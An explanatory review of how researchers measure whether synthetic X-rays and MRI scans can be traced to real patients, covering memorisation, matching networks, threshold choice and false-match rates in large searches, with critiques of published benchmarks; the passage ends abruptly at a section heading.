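# Measuring whether synthetic medical images can be traced to real patients: metrics, thresholds and the privacy claims they support

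## What it means to recognise a patient in a synthetic image

A synthetic medical image looks like an X-ray, MRI scan or CT slice but comes from a generative model, a program that has learned from real scans how such images tend to look. Most come from diffusion models or GANs (generative adversarial networks). A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. A GAN pairs a network that produces images with a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. The *generator* is the model that learned from real patients' scans, a *training image* is one of those scans, and a *held-out image* is a real scan of a patient whose scans were not used for training.

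Hospitals and researchers want synthetic images largely because real scans are hard to share. In *Pioneering new paths* (2024), a review of generative models in neurology, Seiler and Ritter argue that a synthetic scan that corresponds to no real patient could escape the restrictions that European and American privacy law place on patient records, allowing research groups in different countries to work on it together. In *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* (2025), Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues go further and describe the "model as a dataset", in which the hospital shares the generator itself and recipients produce as many images as they need. They also point out that scans are harder to anonymise than tables of patient records, because a name can be deleted from its column in a table but some of the identifying information in a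 scan is in the pixels.

The privacy claim depends on the synthetic scan corresponding to no real patient, and ordinary training does not enforce that. A generator is trained to fit a finite set of images, and it can fit them well by reproducing them. *Memorisation* means that the generator reproduces a particular training image, or part of it, beyond what the general pattern of the data explains.

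### How a scan leaks

*A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (Dombrowski and Kainz, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has swallowed a ring and whose X-ray, with the ring visible, goes into a training set. An attacker who knows about the ring obtains the synthetic images and searches them for rings. If the generator has learned only that rings sometimes appear in bodies, the search will return rings in many different bodies and reveal nothing about the patient. But if the generator reproduces the ring together with that patient's ribs, heart and lungs, the attacker now has the patient's X-ray, including any disease visible on it.

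Dombrowski and Kainz planted an artificial mark in a single chest X-ray, trained generators on sets of different sizes containing that image, and produced 30,000 images from each generator. With 875 training images, 47 of the 30,000 showed both the mark and the patient. Copying training images at random would have produced about 34, so for this image the generator was more or less copying its training data. The count fell to 5 with 1,750 training images, to 1 with 3,500, and to none with 7,001 or more. The zero at the largest size, 28,007, is weaker evidence than it looks, because random copying would have produced the marked image only about once in 30,000 draws and would have missed it about a third of the time.

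Factors other than size also affect copying. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) lists repeated training images, very specific captions and long training as things that make it worse. Captions can have a large effect. When Dombrowski and Kainz put the same mark in 20 chest X-rays with unusual report texts and then prompted the generator with those texts, 180 generated images reproduced a marked original, where perfect copying would have given 200. When the marked X-rays had commonplace reports, they found no copies. In these prompted experiments, the generator never reproduced a mark that occurred only once. This is reassuring for the patient with the ring, but it also suggests that synthetic data may leave out rare findings.

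### Four different events

People use "recognising a patient" for at least four things, and they differ in what an attacker needs.

| Event | What it establishes | What the attacker must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | The synthetic image shows the same picture as one training image, up to noise, blur, shift or contrast | The released images, plus the training image or a distinctive detail of it |
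| Same-patient match | The synthetic image appears to show a training patient's body, though it copies no single image | The released images, plus another scan of the patient |
| Membership inference | A given person's image was in the training set | That person's image, plus the model or a large sample of its output |
| Re-identification | The synthetic image belongs to a known real person | A released image with a trace of the patient, plus outside information that ties the trace to a name |

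A user can receive a near-copy of a patient's scan without recognising it. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that releases a brain-MRI generator. A user types a generic prompt and receives a near-replica of a training scan. The user needed no knowledge of the patient to obtain it, but also cannot tell it from a plausible invention, because realism does not prove that an image came from the training data. Proving that requires comparing the image with the original, which usually only the hospital has. The ring matters because it substitutes for the missing original.

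A same-patient match would occur if the generator reproduced the ring patient's ribcage and heart outline in a different posture, without the ring. Filtering for rings would miss this image, but an attacker with an X-ray from the patient's later visit to another hospital might still notice that the anatomy matches. In practice, there is no sharp line between same-patient matches and near-copies. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) counts images with altered intensities and added noise as memorised because such changes leave the patient's anatomy intact.

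Membership inference does not always involve a synthetic image. In another scenario from Tonekaboni and colleagues, a researcher feeds a known patient's tissue slide to a public model trained on a breast cancer cohort. The model's internal similarity scores for the slide are closer to those for training examples than to those for comparable slides from elsewhere. This suggests that the patient was in the cohort, which reveals, or comes close to revealing, a breast cancer diagnosis. *The Data Sharing Paradox of Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar inference by a health insurer, which compares its clients' records with synthetic data from a clinical trial to infer who took part.

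To re-identify a patient from an image, someone must link the image to a name. Tonekaboni and colleagues concede that a brain scan without a name reveals little on its own. The risk grows when someone can combine the scan with other information, such as knowing that the training scans came from a particular hospital's tumour clinic.

A near-copy will nearly always be a same-patient match too, but a same-patient match need not be a near-copy. Either is evidence of membership in the training set if the match is genuine. Usually an auditor computes the score with access to the whole training set, which few attackers have. An audit therefore measures whether there are matches to find, but not how easily an outsider could find them.

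### The recipe behind the scores

Most of the scores that compare images follow the same steps. Take a synthetic image x and training images x₁ to x_N. Represent each of them in a form φ that permits comparison, either the pixels themselves or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image so that distance between lists stands for dissimilarity. Compute a *similarity score* between x and every training image, and keep the best:

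s(x) = max over i of sim(φ(x), φ(xᵢ))

If s(x) reaches a *threshold* τ, flag the image. Then report the share of synthetic images flagged.

Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026) show in *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* that the comparison needs only simple methods. They aligned real brain scans to a common template, evened out the brightness, digitally removed the skull and compared the results point by point using standard measures such as correlation. The scores for all pairs formed two peaks, and the researchers set the threshold in the dip between them. They judged each pair separately (a *pair test*), which is importantly different from keeping the best match over a whole collection (a *pool search*).

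Each step in the recipe also determines which event the number measures. Pixel comparison finds near-copies but can easily miss the same body in another posture. A network trained to tell patients apart may flag both cases without distinguishing between them. The final rate also depends on what is counted. If a generator copies one patient a thousand times, the rate is high when counting flagged synthetic images but very low when counting the training images that leaked. Achterberg and colleagues note that the field has no shared threshold τ for when the risk is absent.

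### Counting the errors

Judging a score requires pairs of images already known to come from the same patient or from different patients. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) tested a network on 100,000 pairs of real chest X-rays. In half of the pairs, both images came from the same patient.

| | Flagged as same patient | Not flagged | Total |
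|---|---|---|---|
| Same patient | 46,434 | 3,566 | 50,000 |
| Different patients | 889 | 49,111 | 50,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true matches that the test flags, here 46,434 out of 50,000, or 92.9%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-matches that it flags, here 889 out of 50,000, or 1.8%. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but cannot raise either. The *AUC* does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random true match scores higher than a random non-match, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The network's AUC was 0.994.

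A score with a high AUC can still produce unreliable flags if the threshold is poorly chosen. Sharma and colleagues tested the correlation score on a small dataset of five volunteers scanned at eight sites, where it reached an AUC of 0.961. Bad images at two sites distorted the automatic choice of threshold, and the test then flagged about 93% of the pairs from different people. With a threshold taken from other data, the same scores gave no false positives and a sensitivity of 87%.

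The share of flagged pairs that are true matches also depends on how common true matches are among the pairs tested. Packhäuser and colleagues' network was right about 98% of the pairs it flagged as matches, but half of all the pairs tested were true matches. If there had been one true match for every thousand non-matches, the same error rates would have made only about 5% of the flagged pairs true matches.

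### Bodies as fingerprints

These results also show that a scan can identify a patient without a name or a face. Packhäuser and colleagues worked with ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, and attention maps suggested that their network relied on the shape of the lungs and ribs. New diseases on the later image had little effect on its performance. A variant with slightly higher sensitivity recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. In the attack they consider, someone with an X-ray of a known person uses it to find that patient and their diagnoses in a supposedly anonymous dataset.

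Brain scans seem to be at least as distinctive. Sharma and colleagues used scans of 227 people from an Alzheimer's study, which had scanned each person in two phases, on different scanners and mostly one to three years apart. They separated same-person from different-person pairs without error, even though some participants had developed dementia between scans. But 227 people is a small pool, and the researchers stress that linking two scans does not by itself reveal the person's name.

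Whole-head MRI scans can lead more directly to a patient's name, because software can reconstruct the face from them. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) used free software to match photographs of 182 volunteers to their scans and were correct 58–59% of the time. They cite accuracy of up to 98% for a commercial product.

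All of this evidence concerns real scans. A synthetic image may reproduce anatomy less faithfully, and a score that cleanly separates pairs of real scans could behave differently on synthetic ones. Sharma and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

### Searching a large pool

Suppose a single comparison between two different people produces a false match with probability f. It stays clean with probability 1 − f. If N comparisons are independent, all of them stay clean with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

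1 − (1 − f)^N

Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, derives this for searches of biometric databases. For f = 0.1%, which sounds like an excellent test:

| Images searched (N) | Chance of at least one false match | Expected number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

When N × f is small, the chance of at least one false match is roughly N × f. This gives Daugman's rule that a search of N records needs a test about N times better than a single comparison does. To keep the risk at 1% against 10,000 training images, f must be about one in a million. If f is 1.8%, as in the chest X-ray table, a search through 100 strangers would produce a false match 83% of the time.

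That figure is a little unfair to Packhäuser and colleagues, who did not choose their threshold for searching a pool of images. When they ranked images by similarity instead, the top one belonged to the right patient 99.6% of the time. But ranking assumes that the patient has another image in the pool. A synthetic image may not belong to any real patient, yet ranking will always return a nearest training image.

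A pair test does not reveal the problem either. In the simulations of *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019), pair error rates stayed flat as the pool grew from 1,000 to 64,000 people. But the best score among the strangers rises as the pool grows. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) explains that, for faces, a larger pool is more likely to contain a strong lookalike.

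Real comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same synthetic image. ChestX-ray14 also has between three and four images per patient on average, and images of the same patient will tend to match or fail together. In an extreme case, where 10,000 images form blocks of ten that always match or fail together, they behave like 1,000 independent comparisons, and the chance of at least one false match drops from near certainty to 63%. The expected number of false matches is still ten, because expectations add up with or without independence, but fewer synthetic images have any false match and those that do have several. Whatever the correlation, the chance of at least one false match lies between f and N × f.

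An average f can also mislead because f varies from image to image. The US standards institute NIST tests face-recognition software, and its *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* replaces the single f with a separate rate for each combination of demographic groups. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) concludes that people from groups with many members in the pool suffer more false matches. A synthetic X-ray of an elderly man, compared with a training set full of elderly men, presumably has a higher risk of a false match than random pairs would suggest. NIST also warns that some search programs adjust their scores so that pool size has no effect, and the formula fails for those programs. It is safer for an auditor to run the full search with held-out images and count the same-patient flags, all of which are errors.

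An audit repeats the search for every synthetic image, which multiplies the errors again. Even a classifier that looks for just one patient with 99.9% accuracy will make about 50 mistakes over 50,000 images, so Dombrowski and Kainz checked flagged images by hand where necessary.

An attacker who wants a name also succeeds less often as the pool of candidates grows. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, give the example of a method that identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000; their model predicts about 21% for 10,000. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, simulated matching photographs to brain scans in which software had replaced the face with an average one. They set the simulation to reproduce a published success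 rate of about 38% among 157 people. Among the 865,000 adults aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh area, the simulated rate fell to 0.6%. Outside information helps the attacker by shrinking the pool. Knowing the person's sex, race and age to within five years reduced it to about 6,500 people and raised the rate to 8.6%.

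## Patient-matching networks for chest X-rays

Packhäuser and colleagues built their matching network to warn that public X-rays can identify patients. Other researchers soon applied it to synthetic X-rays, and it now provides the main privacy score in a benchmark of eleven generators. It is attractive because it might detect same-patient matches that pixel comparison would miss, but a high score is hard to interpret when one of the two images is synthetic.

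### From two X-rays to one score

The network is *Siamese*, meaning that two identical branches with the same weights process the two images. Each branch is a ResNet-50, a standard image network that had already learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Packhäuser and colleagues replaced its last layer with one that outputs 128 numbers, so that each X-ray becomes an embedding z. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. The network then takes the absolute difference between the two lists, position by position, and a final layer combines the 128 differences into a weighted sum. A last sigmoid turns the sum into the score:

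s(x₁, x₂) = σ(w · |σ(z₁) − σ(z₂)| + b)

Here w holds the 128 weights and b is a constant. For two identical images, every difference is zero and the score is σ(b), so a useful network needs a large b and weights that mostly lower the score as the embeddings move apart.

Packhäuser and colleagues trained the network on every same-patient pair of images from the training patients in ChestX-ray14, about 400,000 pairs, and an equal number of random pairs from different patients. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data. Training minimised the binary cross-entropy of the network's score s, which is −log s for a same-patient pair and −log(1 − s) for a different-patient pair. This loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

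The AUC rose with the number of training pairs, from 0.861 with 100,000 pairs to 0.945 with 200,000 and 0.990 with 800,000. Drawing new pairs of images from different patients for every pass through the data raised it to the final 0.994, with an accuracy of 95.55% on the 100,000 test pairs.

The network also worked on X-rays from other sources without retraining. Its AUC was 0.987 on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and 0.976 on a mixed collection of COVID-19 images, although its sensitivity on the COVID-19 images fell to 86%. A related network, built for searching, leaves out the merging layers and ranks images by the distance between embeddings. Its top-ranked image came from the right patient for 94% of the CheXpert images and 88% of the COVID-19 images, compared with 99.6% on ChestX-ray14.

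This performance may not come entirely from anatomy. Packhäuser and colleagues suspected that noise patterns, or traces of how a hospital had anonymised its images, might be helping. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, found evidence of a similar effect while developing an anonymiser for the same collection. They trained newer matching networks to link an X-ray that had passed through an image-compression network to another scan of the same patient. The best one reached an AUC of 0.961, but this fell to 0.921 when the different-patient pairs had similar acquisition settings. So the network's apparent ability to recognise patients depends partly on how the X-rays were taken. A generator could presumably learn those settings from thousands of X-rays without memorising any patient.

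### Is the score a probability?

The score lies between 0 and 1, and people often read it as the probability that two images show the same patient. In theory, minimising cross-entropy with unlimited data and a flexible enough network would produce exactly that probability for pairs like those in training. Such a score is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 80% of pairs that score 0.8 are true matches.

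The catch is in "like those in training". Half of the training pairs were same-patient pairs, so a calibrated score of 0.5 means that the two images look equally typical of a match and of a non-match. In a collection with a different share of matches, the odds change:

odds of a match = s/(1 − s) × (number of matches / number of non-matches)

| Score | Chance of a match if half the pairs match | Chance of a match with one match per 1,000 non-matches |
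|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 0.6% |
| 0.996 | 99.6% | 20% |

Even a perfectly calibrated score needs a correction before it gives the probability that a synthetic image shows a training patient. That correction depends on the number of true matches, which is what the audit is meant to measure.

Real networks are also rarely this well calibrated. They tend to become overconfident with long training, and the training data here contained no synthetic images. Packhäuser and colleagues caution that their results "do not necessarily reflect true measures of certainty". Accuracy and AUC cannot show whether a network is well calibrated. Squaring all its scores, for example, would change its calibration but not its AUC. A high AUC also does not guarantee that a network is useful in a large pool. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025) report in *LCMem* that retrained Siamese networks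 recovered at most 7% of same-patient pairs in such a pool at a suitably strict threshold.

### Using the score as a filter

Packhäuser, Folle and colleagues (2022), in *Generation of Anonymous Chest Radiographs Using Latent Diffusion Models*, used the two networks to filter a synthetic dataset. For each synthetic X-ray, the search network found the most similar training image and the matching network scored the pair. They treated the score as a probability, discarded the synthetic image if the score exceeded 0.5, and called the remaining images anonymous. A disease classifier trained on the images from their diffusion model reached an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 with real X-rays, so the filtered data were still useful. But they do not report how many images the filter removed. The 0.5 threshold is also natural for a set in which half the pairs come from the same patient, which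 is very different from pairing each synthetic image with its best match among roughly 39,000 training images.

Filtering images does not help a hospital that wants to share the generator, since recipients can produce new images that nobody has filtered. Fernandez, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Distillation*, proposed a way around this:

1. Train a generator on real X-rays, with a radiologist's summary as the text prompt for each.
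2. Generate ten images for every training prompt.
3. Drop each image that scores 0.5 or more against the real X-ray belonging to its prompt.
4. From the images that remain, keep the one that fits the prompt best.
5. Train a second generator on these images alone, and share only that one.

They used 40,960 training images from 23,268 patients in MIMIC-CXR, a large research collection of chest X-rays with reports. They also retrained the matching network from scratch on their own data, repeating the scarcer same-patient pairs so that they were as common as different-patient pairs. On a balanced set of 101,592 real pairs, the retrained network reached 99.16% accuracy and an AUC of 0.9994, better than the original network.

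Their main outcome is the "re-identification ratio", the share of synthetic images with a score at or above the threshold. Despite the name it counts suspected same-patient matches, because nobody links an image to a known person. They measured it on 40,000 images from each of four set-ups:

| First generator | Prompted with training texts; compared with the X-ray belonging to the text | No prompt; compared with the nearest training X-ray |
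|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Pre-trained on web images | 2.2% | 3.4% |

Fernandez and colleagues note that images made without a prompt had higher ratios. However, the table's two columns use different searches. Each prompted image is compared with a single real X-ray, while each unprompted image is compared with the best candidate from the whole training set, which allows many more chances of a false match. The prompted test would also miss an image that reproduces some other training patient. The table therefore cannot show whether prompting makes a generator safer.

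The lower ratios are also close to what the network's errors could produce. An accuracy of 99.16% on 101,592 pairs means about 850 errors. Fernandez and colleagues do not report how many were missed matches and how many were false matches, but if all were false matches, the false-positive rate would be 1.7%. A ratio of 1.5% could then consist entirely of false matches. This is the extreme case, and errors could be more or less frequent on synthetic images than on real ones. A ratio this small should therefore be reported with a measured false-positive rate.

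The same problem affects the main result. For images prompted with the training texts, the ratio fell from 4.24% with the first generator to 1.34% with the second. Usefulness fell modestly. A disease classifier had an AUC of 0.863 when trained on real images, 0.830 with the first generator's images and 0.810 with the second's. The second generator was not trained on real X-rays, so any patient it reproduces must have been in an image that the filter missed. The remaining 1.34% might be such patients or false matches.

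The drop probably does mean that something became rarer, but the same network selected the second generator's training images and evaluated its output. Features that this network flags will therefore become less common, while traces it cannot detect pass through both stages. Paul and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the network used in training separate from every network used in evaluation. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure the risk only as well as their network can detect it, and that their definition of re-identifiability depends on the metric and the threshold.

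### Why a flat curve does not validate the threshold

When Fernandez and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.05 to 0.90, the ratio hardly changed, so they settled on 0.5. It is tempting to read this as a sign that the threshold is sound. To see why it is not, let R(τ) be the share of synthetic images that score at least τ. Then

R(0.05) − R(0.90) = share of images that score from 0.05 up to just below 0.90

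If the curve is flat, this share is close to zero. Nearly every image scores either below 0.05 or above 0.90.

With a sigmoid output, the share of synthetic images flagged as matches can easily stay the same across a wide range of thresholds. A score of 0.05 corresponds to a weighted sum of about −2.9, and 0.90 to about 2.2. If training has driven the sums to around −10 for most pairs and +10 for the rest, any threshold between the two groups flags the same images. This stability doesn't show whether the high scores are correct. If 20 of 1,000 synthetic images score 0.99 and the other 980 score 0.01, the share flagged is 2% at every threshold in between, whether the 20 images show training patients or people who do not exist.

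The curve shows that Fernandez and colleagues did not get their ratios through a lucky choice of 0.5 as the threshold. To validate the threshold, though, they would have needed synthetic images whose status they knew, or at least a comparison with patients the generator had never seen. Extreme scores also make the network awkward to adapt to a pool search. To reduce false matches to one in a million, an auditor would have to set the threshold far above 0.90, where the sigmoid compresses large differences in the weighted sum into the last few decimal places, so the sum itself would be a better scale.

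### Eleven generators in one benchmark

In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) made the matching score part of a standard test for generators that produce chest X-rays from text. They trained nine generators for 20 passes over the same 237,388 images from MIMIC-CXR and added two existing ones unchanged. For the privacy test, they took 2,000 training X-rays, gave each one's report text to a generator ten times, and scored the ten results against that X-ray. They kept the highest of the ten scores and counted the X-ray as high-risk if that score was above 0.85.

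Their formal definition is broader than this experiment, which is a pair test with ten attempts. Under the definition, a synthetic image is re-identified if it reaches the threshold with *any* training image, so checking it would require a pool search through all 237,388.

Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that any single learned metric can be unreliable, so they add two distances, one between pixel values and one between embeddings from RadDino, a network trained on 838,000 X-rays. For both, a larger distance from the original should mean less risk.

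| Generator | X-rays flagged, of 2,000 | Average matching score (best of ten) | Embedding distance | Pixel distance | Disease classifier AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 498 | 0.572 | 0.583 | 144 | 0.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 454 | 0.533 | 0.588 | 144 | 0.65 |
| Sana | 442 | 0.551 | 0.540 | 163 | 0.73 |
| PixArt-Σ | 442 | 0.548 | 0.561 | 160 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 434 | 0.539 | 0.592 | 143 | 0.68 |
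| LLM-CXR | 419 | 0.537 | 0.557 | 150 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 392 | 0.503 | 0.592 | 146 | 0.64 |
| RadEdit | 380 | 0.481 | 0.560 | 145 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 236 | 0.365 | 0.601 | 147 | 0.54 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 223 | 0.513 | 0.591 | 146 | 0.53 |
| Flux.1-Dev | 196 | 0.404 | 0.595 | 156 | 0.46 |

The last column, from a different part of the benchmark, gives the performance of a disease classifier trained only on the generator's images and tested on real X-rays, averaged over 14 findings. A classifier trained on real images scores 0.73.

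Which generator looks safest depends on the privacy measure. Sana has the largest pixel distance but the smallest embedding distance. Lumina 2.0 has an average matching score close to those of the older generators, but only about half as many flagged X-rays. The two distances have neither a threshold nor a reference value from real pairs, so they can rank generators but cannot confirm that an image flagged by the matching network is too close to its original.

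Between 10% and 25% of the X-rays were flagged, and every generator produced at least one score above 0.99. Dutt and colleagues conclude that all the generators produce images that someone could re-identify with high confidence. But ten attempts per X-ray give ten chances of a false match. If the attempts were independent, then by the pool-search formula a false-positive rate between 1.0% and 2.8% per comparison would produce the whole range from 196 to 498 without any memorisation. The original network had a false-positive rate of 1.8% on random real pairs. Its threshold was probably lower than the 0.85 used here, so false matches should be rarer here. However, the images here are synthetic and share a report text with the original X-ray, which could make false matches more common. Without a measured false-positive rate for these images, the counts could reflect a serious leak or almost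 none.

The three generators with the fewest flags are the largest ones that Dutt and colleagues trained. They adapted these with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They suggest that this leaves less capacity for memorisation, which is plausible. But the same three generators have by far the worst results in the last column, with classifiers close to chance or slightly below it, so their images evidently fail to show the diseases in the prompts. A synthetic image that doesn't match its prompt will resemble the original X-ray less in many ways, and its matching score may fall for reasons unrelated to privacy.

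Paul and colleagues warn that a matching network may fail on altered images because it was not trained on similar ones, even though the patient is still recognisable. They cite an earlier anonymiser, PriCheXy-Net, which had reportedly reduced the AUC for matching patients to 0.577. When they trained matching networks on its output, the networks reached an AUC of 0.784 at linking an altered X-ray to its original and 0.826 at linking it to another scan of the patient. The protocols differ, so the lack of training on altered images may not explain the whole gap. Still, a low score from a network trained only on real X-rays is weak evidence of safety.

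### Are synthetic X-rays as risky as real ones?

The current version of the benchmark, which Dutt and colleagues published in 2026, includes a comparison with real patients. They ran the matching network on pairs of real X-rays taken from the same MIMIC-CXR patients at different times and found an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.551 for Sana and 0.572 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. These scores do not support their conclusion that a typical synthetic image puts a patient at about as much risk of re-identification as a real X-ray does, which would mean that replacing real X-rays with synthetic ones protects hardly anyone.

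The comparison sets a best-of-ten average for synthetic images against single pairs of real ones. Dutt and colleagues state that they keep the maximum score over the ten images, and they label the same averages as maximum scores in an appendix. They describe no such selection for the real pairs. Selection can raise the average a lot. If each synthetic image independently scored either 0 or 1, and only 7.7% scored 1, the best-of-ten average would be 0.55. Ten images from the same prompt are not independent, so the true effect is likely to be smaller, but the average single synthetic image must still score lower than the table suggests. A fair comparison would use one synthetic image per prompt.

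The synthetic and real pairs also differ in what they contain. Dutt and colleagues compare a synthetic image with the very X-ray whose report prompted it, while a real pair consists of two different X-rays of the same patient. Paul and colleagues treat these as separate risks, and a near-copy ought to score higher than a follow-up scan taken years later. When Dutt and colleagues used the original MIMIC-CXR report summaries as captions, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.725, well above the real pairs. That doesn't mean its images resemble the patients more than the patients' own X-rays do. The 0.59 is therefore not the "realistic limit" that Dutt and colleagues take it to be.

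The most important omission in Dutt and colleagues' report is the average score for real X-rays from different patients. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the synthetic average of 0.55 is alarming. It would be if different patients averaged 0.05, even allowing for the selection. But if they averaged 0.50, the score would barely separate people, and 0.55 would be roughly what one would expect from any two chest X-rays.

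*FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for generating and analysing facial images of people with rare diseases, shows how much this baseline can change the interpretation. In a test using LPIPS, a common measure of visual similarity, synthetic faces fell suspiciously close to training images more often than held-out faces did at nearly every threshold. But the distribution of distances between photographs of the same patient overlapped with the distribution for different patients by 0.836, where 1 would mean they were identical. LPIPS therefore barely distinguishes one patient from another, so it cannot show that the generator has reproduced a particular patient. The closeness reflects the kind of images in the training set.

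CheXGenBench's average score of 0.59 for real same-patient pairs is puzzlingly low. Fernandez and colleagues' network, which has the same design and was also used on MIMIC-CXR, correctly matched over 98% of such pairs at a threshold of 0.5. If its scores for those pairs were as extreme as its scores for synthetic images, they would average at least 0.88. With an average of 0.59, at most 69% of CheXGenBench's real same-patient pairs can score above the benchmark's threshold of 0.85, because a larger share would raise the average. The benchmark's network must therefore miss at least about 30% of true matches.

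The scores for synthetic images are also distributed differently from those of Fernandez and colleagues, whose flat curve implies that their scores were all below 0.05 or above 0.90. If the Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores followed that pattern, with 434 of 2,000 X-rays flagged, their average could be at most 0.26, but it is 0.54. Many scores must therefore lie in the middle, so the choice of 0.85 as the threshold matters here in a way that 0.5 did not for Fernandez and colleagues.

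The two networks may have different weights. Dutt and colleagues cite the original design but do not state whether they used the weights trained on ChestX-ray14 or retrained the network on MIMIC-CXR, as Fernandez and colleagues did. The original weights could give lower scores on another hospital's images while still ranking pairs well. Those weights' high AUC on CheXpert does not rule this out, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Image preparation could also matter. According to RSNA's *UK Multi-hospital Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Dataset for Patient Reidentification (2006–2019)*, poor alignment and cropping in outside collections contributed to false matches by another network, whose tests included MIMIC-CXR. Or the real pairs may have been unusually hard to match, for instance if they mixed frontal and side views. Each explanation has different implications for the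 0.85 threshold, and Dutt and colleagues do not give enough detail to choose between them.

The score is still useful. Dutt and colleagues use a learned network because pixel distance can miss a patient whose image has changed in contrast or posture, and such networks can recognise people in real X-rays taken years apart. Taking the worst of ten images also makes sense for a hospital that plans to release a generator, because recipients can produce as many images as they like. The score is more convincing when used to compare two versions of the same generator. Replacing the original report summaries with more detailed texts, which omit some wording that earlier work had linked to memorisation, lowered the average score for Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.725 to 0.539. The closest embedding and pixel distances also grew. Because the network and the type of generator stayed the same, the agreement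 between the three measures is reasonable evidence that the new texts made the images less similar to their originals.

Dutt and colleagues recommend access controls for synthetic datasets, advice that does not depend on the comparison with real patients. A missing baseline is equally a problem for a hospital that wants to use a low score as proof of anonymity.

### Disease as a clue to identity

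Dutt and colleagues also report that synthetic X-rays showing disease have "notably higher" re-identification risks than healthy ones, but they give no figures. They infer that generators are more likely to memorise a patient's anatomy when the prompt describes a distinctive disease, and warn that an average over all patients will understate the risk to the sickest. This would matter because sick patients have more to lose from exposure.

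Fernandez and colleagues had seen a similar pattern. Nine of the ten prompts that led to the most flagged images described collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs or lung opacity. The generator trained on only 1% of the data, about 410 images, had the lowest re-identification ratio, although smaller training sets usually make copying worse. To explain this, they noted that the three conditions were less common in that 1% and proposed that the generators trained on more data had overfitted to the diseases of particular patients.

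But the matching network might also be using disease to identify patients. Fernandez and colleagues produced heatmaps of the image regions that most affected its score, and in patients with fluid or collapsed tissue these were the diseased areas. A generator that follows its prompt will draw fluid where the report describes it, so the synthetic image will show the same disease as the original. A network that relies on the diseased area may then give the pair a high score even if the ribs and heart were not copied from any real patient.

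Patient-matching networks may learn to rely on shared disease, because it is a useful clue during training. Only patients with repeated scans can supply same-patient pairs, and Paul and colleagues found that in ChestX-ray14 these patients have a disease finding in 50.0% of their images, compared with 26.7% for patients scanned once. A long-lasting disease will also appear in several scans of one person, while two random patients will often have different diseases. Paul and colleagues tried to remove this clue by choosing different-patient pairs with similar findings, but a classifier could still partly predict disease from the part of their representation meant to carry identity, with an AUC of 0.661.

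Packhäuser and colleagues found that new diseases hardly affect sensitivity, so their network can still match a patient whose disease has changed. This does not show how the network scores two strangers with the same disease, so it does not rule out this explanation. Both explanations could well be true, since an unusual disease may make an X-ray easier to memorise and also raise its score against other patients with that disease.

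An auditor could distinguish memorisation from close adherence to the report by prompting the generator with reports from patients it never saw and scoring the results against those patients' real X-rays. As in the benchmark, the images would share a disease with the original and the auditor could keep the best of ten, but the generator could not have memorised the patient. CheXGenBench's 5,034 test images could be used for this, provided none of their patients also appear in the training set. If these held-out prompts also produced flags for 10% to 25% of the X-rays, the benchmark's counts would mostly reflect how well a generator follows a report.

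## Calling an image a copy at the 95th percentile

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, set their threshold using a baseline from different patients, which CheXGenBench lacks. They count a synthetic image as a copy if it is closer to a training image than images of other real patients usually are. By this rule, their generators had memorised an average of 37.2% of the training images, and an average of 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies. Both averages include chance matches, and for two of the four datasets the rule probably allows more of them than "95th percentile" suggests.

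Dar and colleagues studied latent diffusion models, which compress each scan and learn to remove noise from the compressed version. The training data were knee MRI, brain MRI, small blocks of coronary CT around artery plaques, and chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14. They trained two generators, MedDiff and MONAI, on each 3D dataset and a 2D version of MONAI on the X-rays. None of these models took text prompts. Each generator produced as many synthetic images as it had training images.

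### Training a network to spot copies

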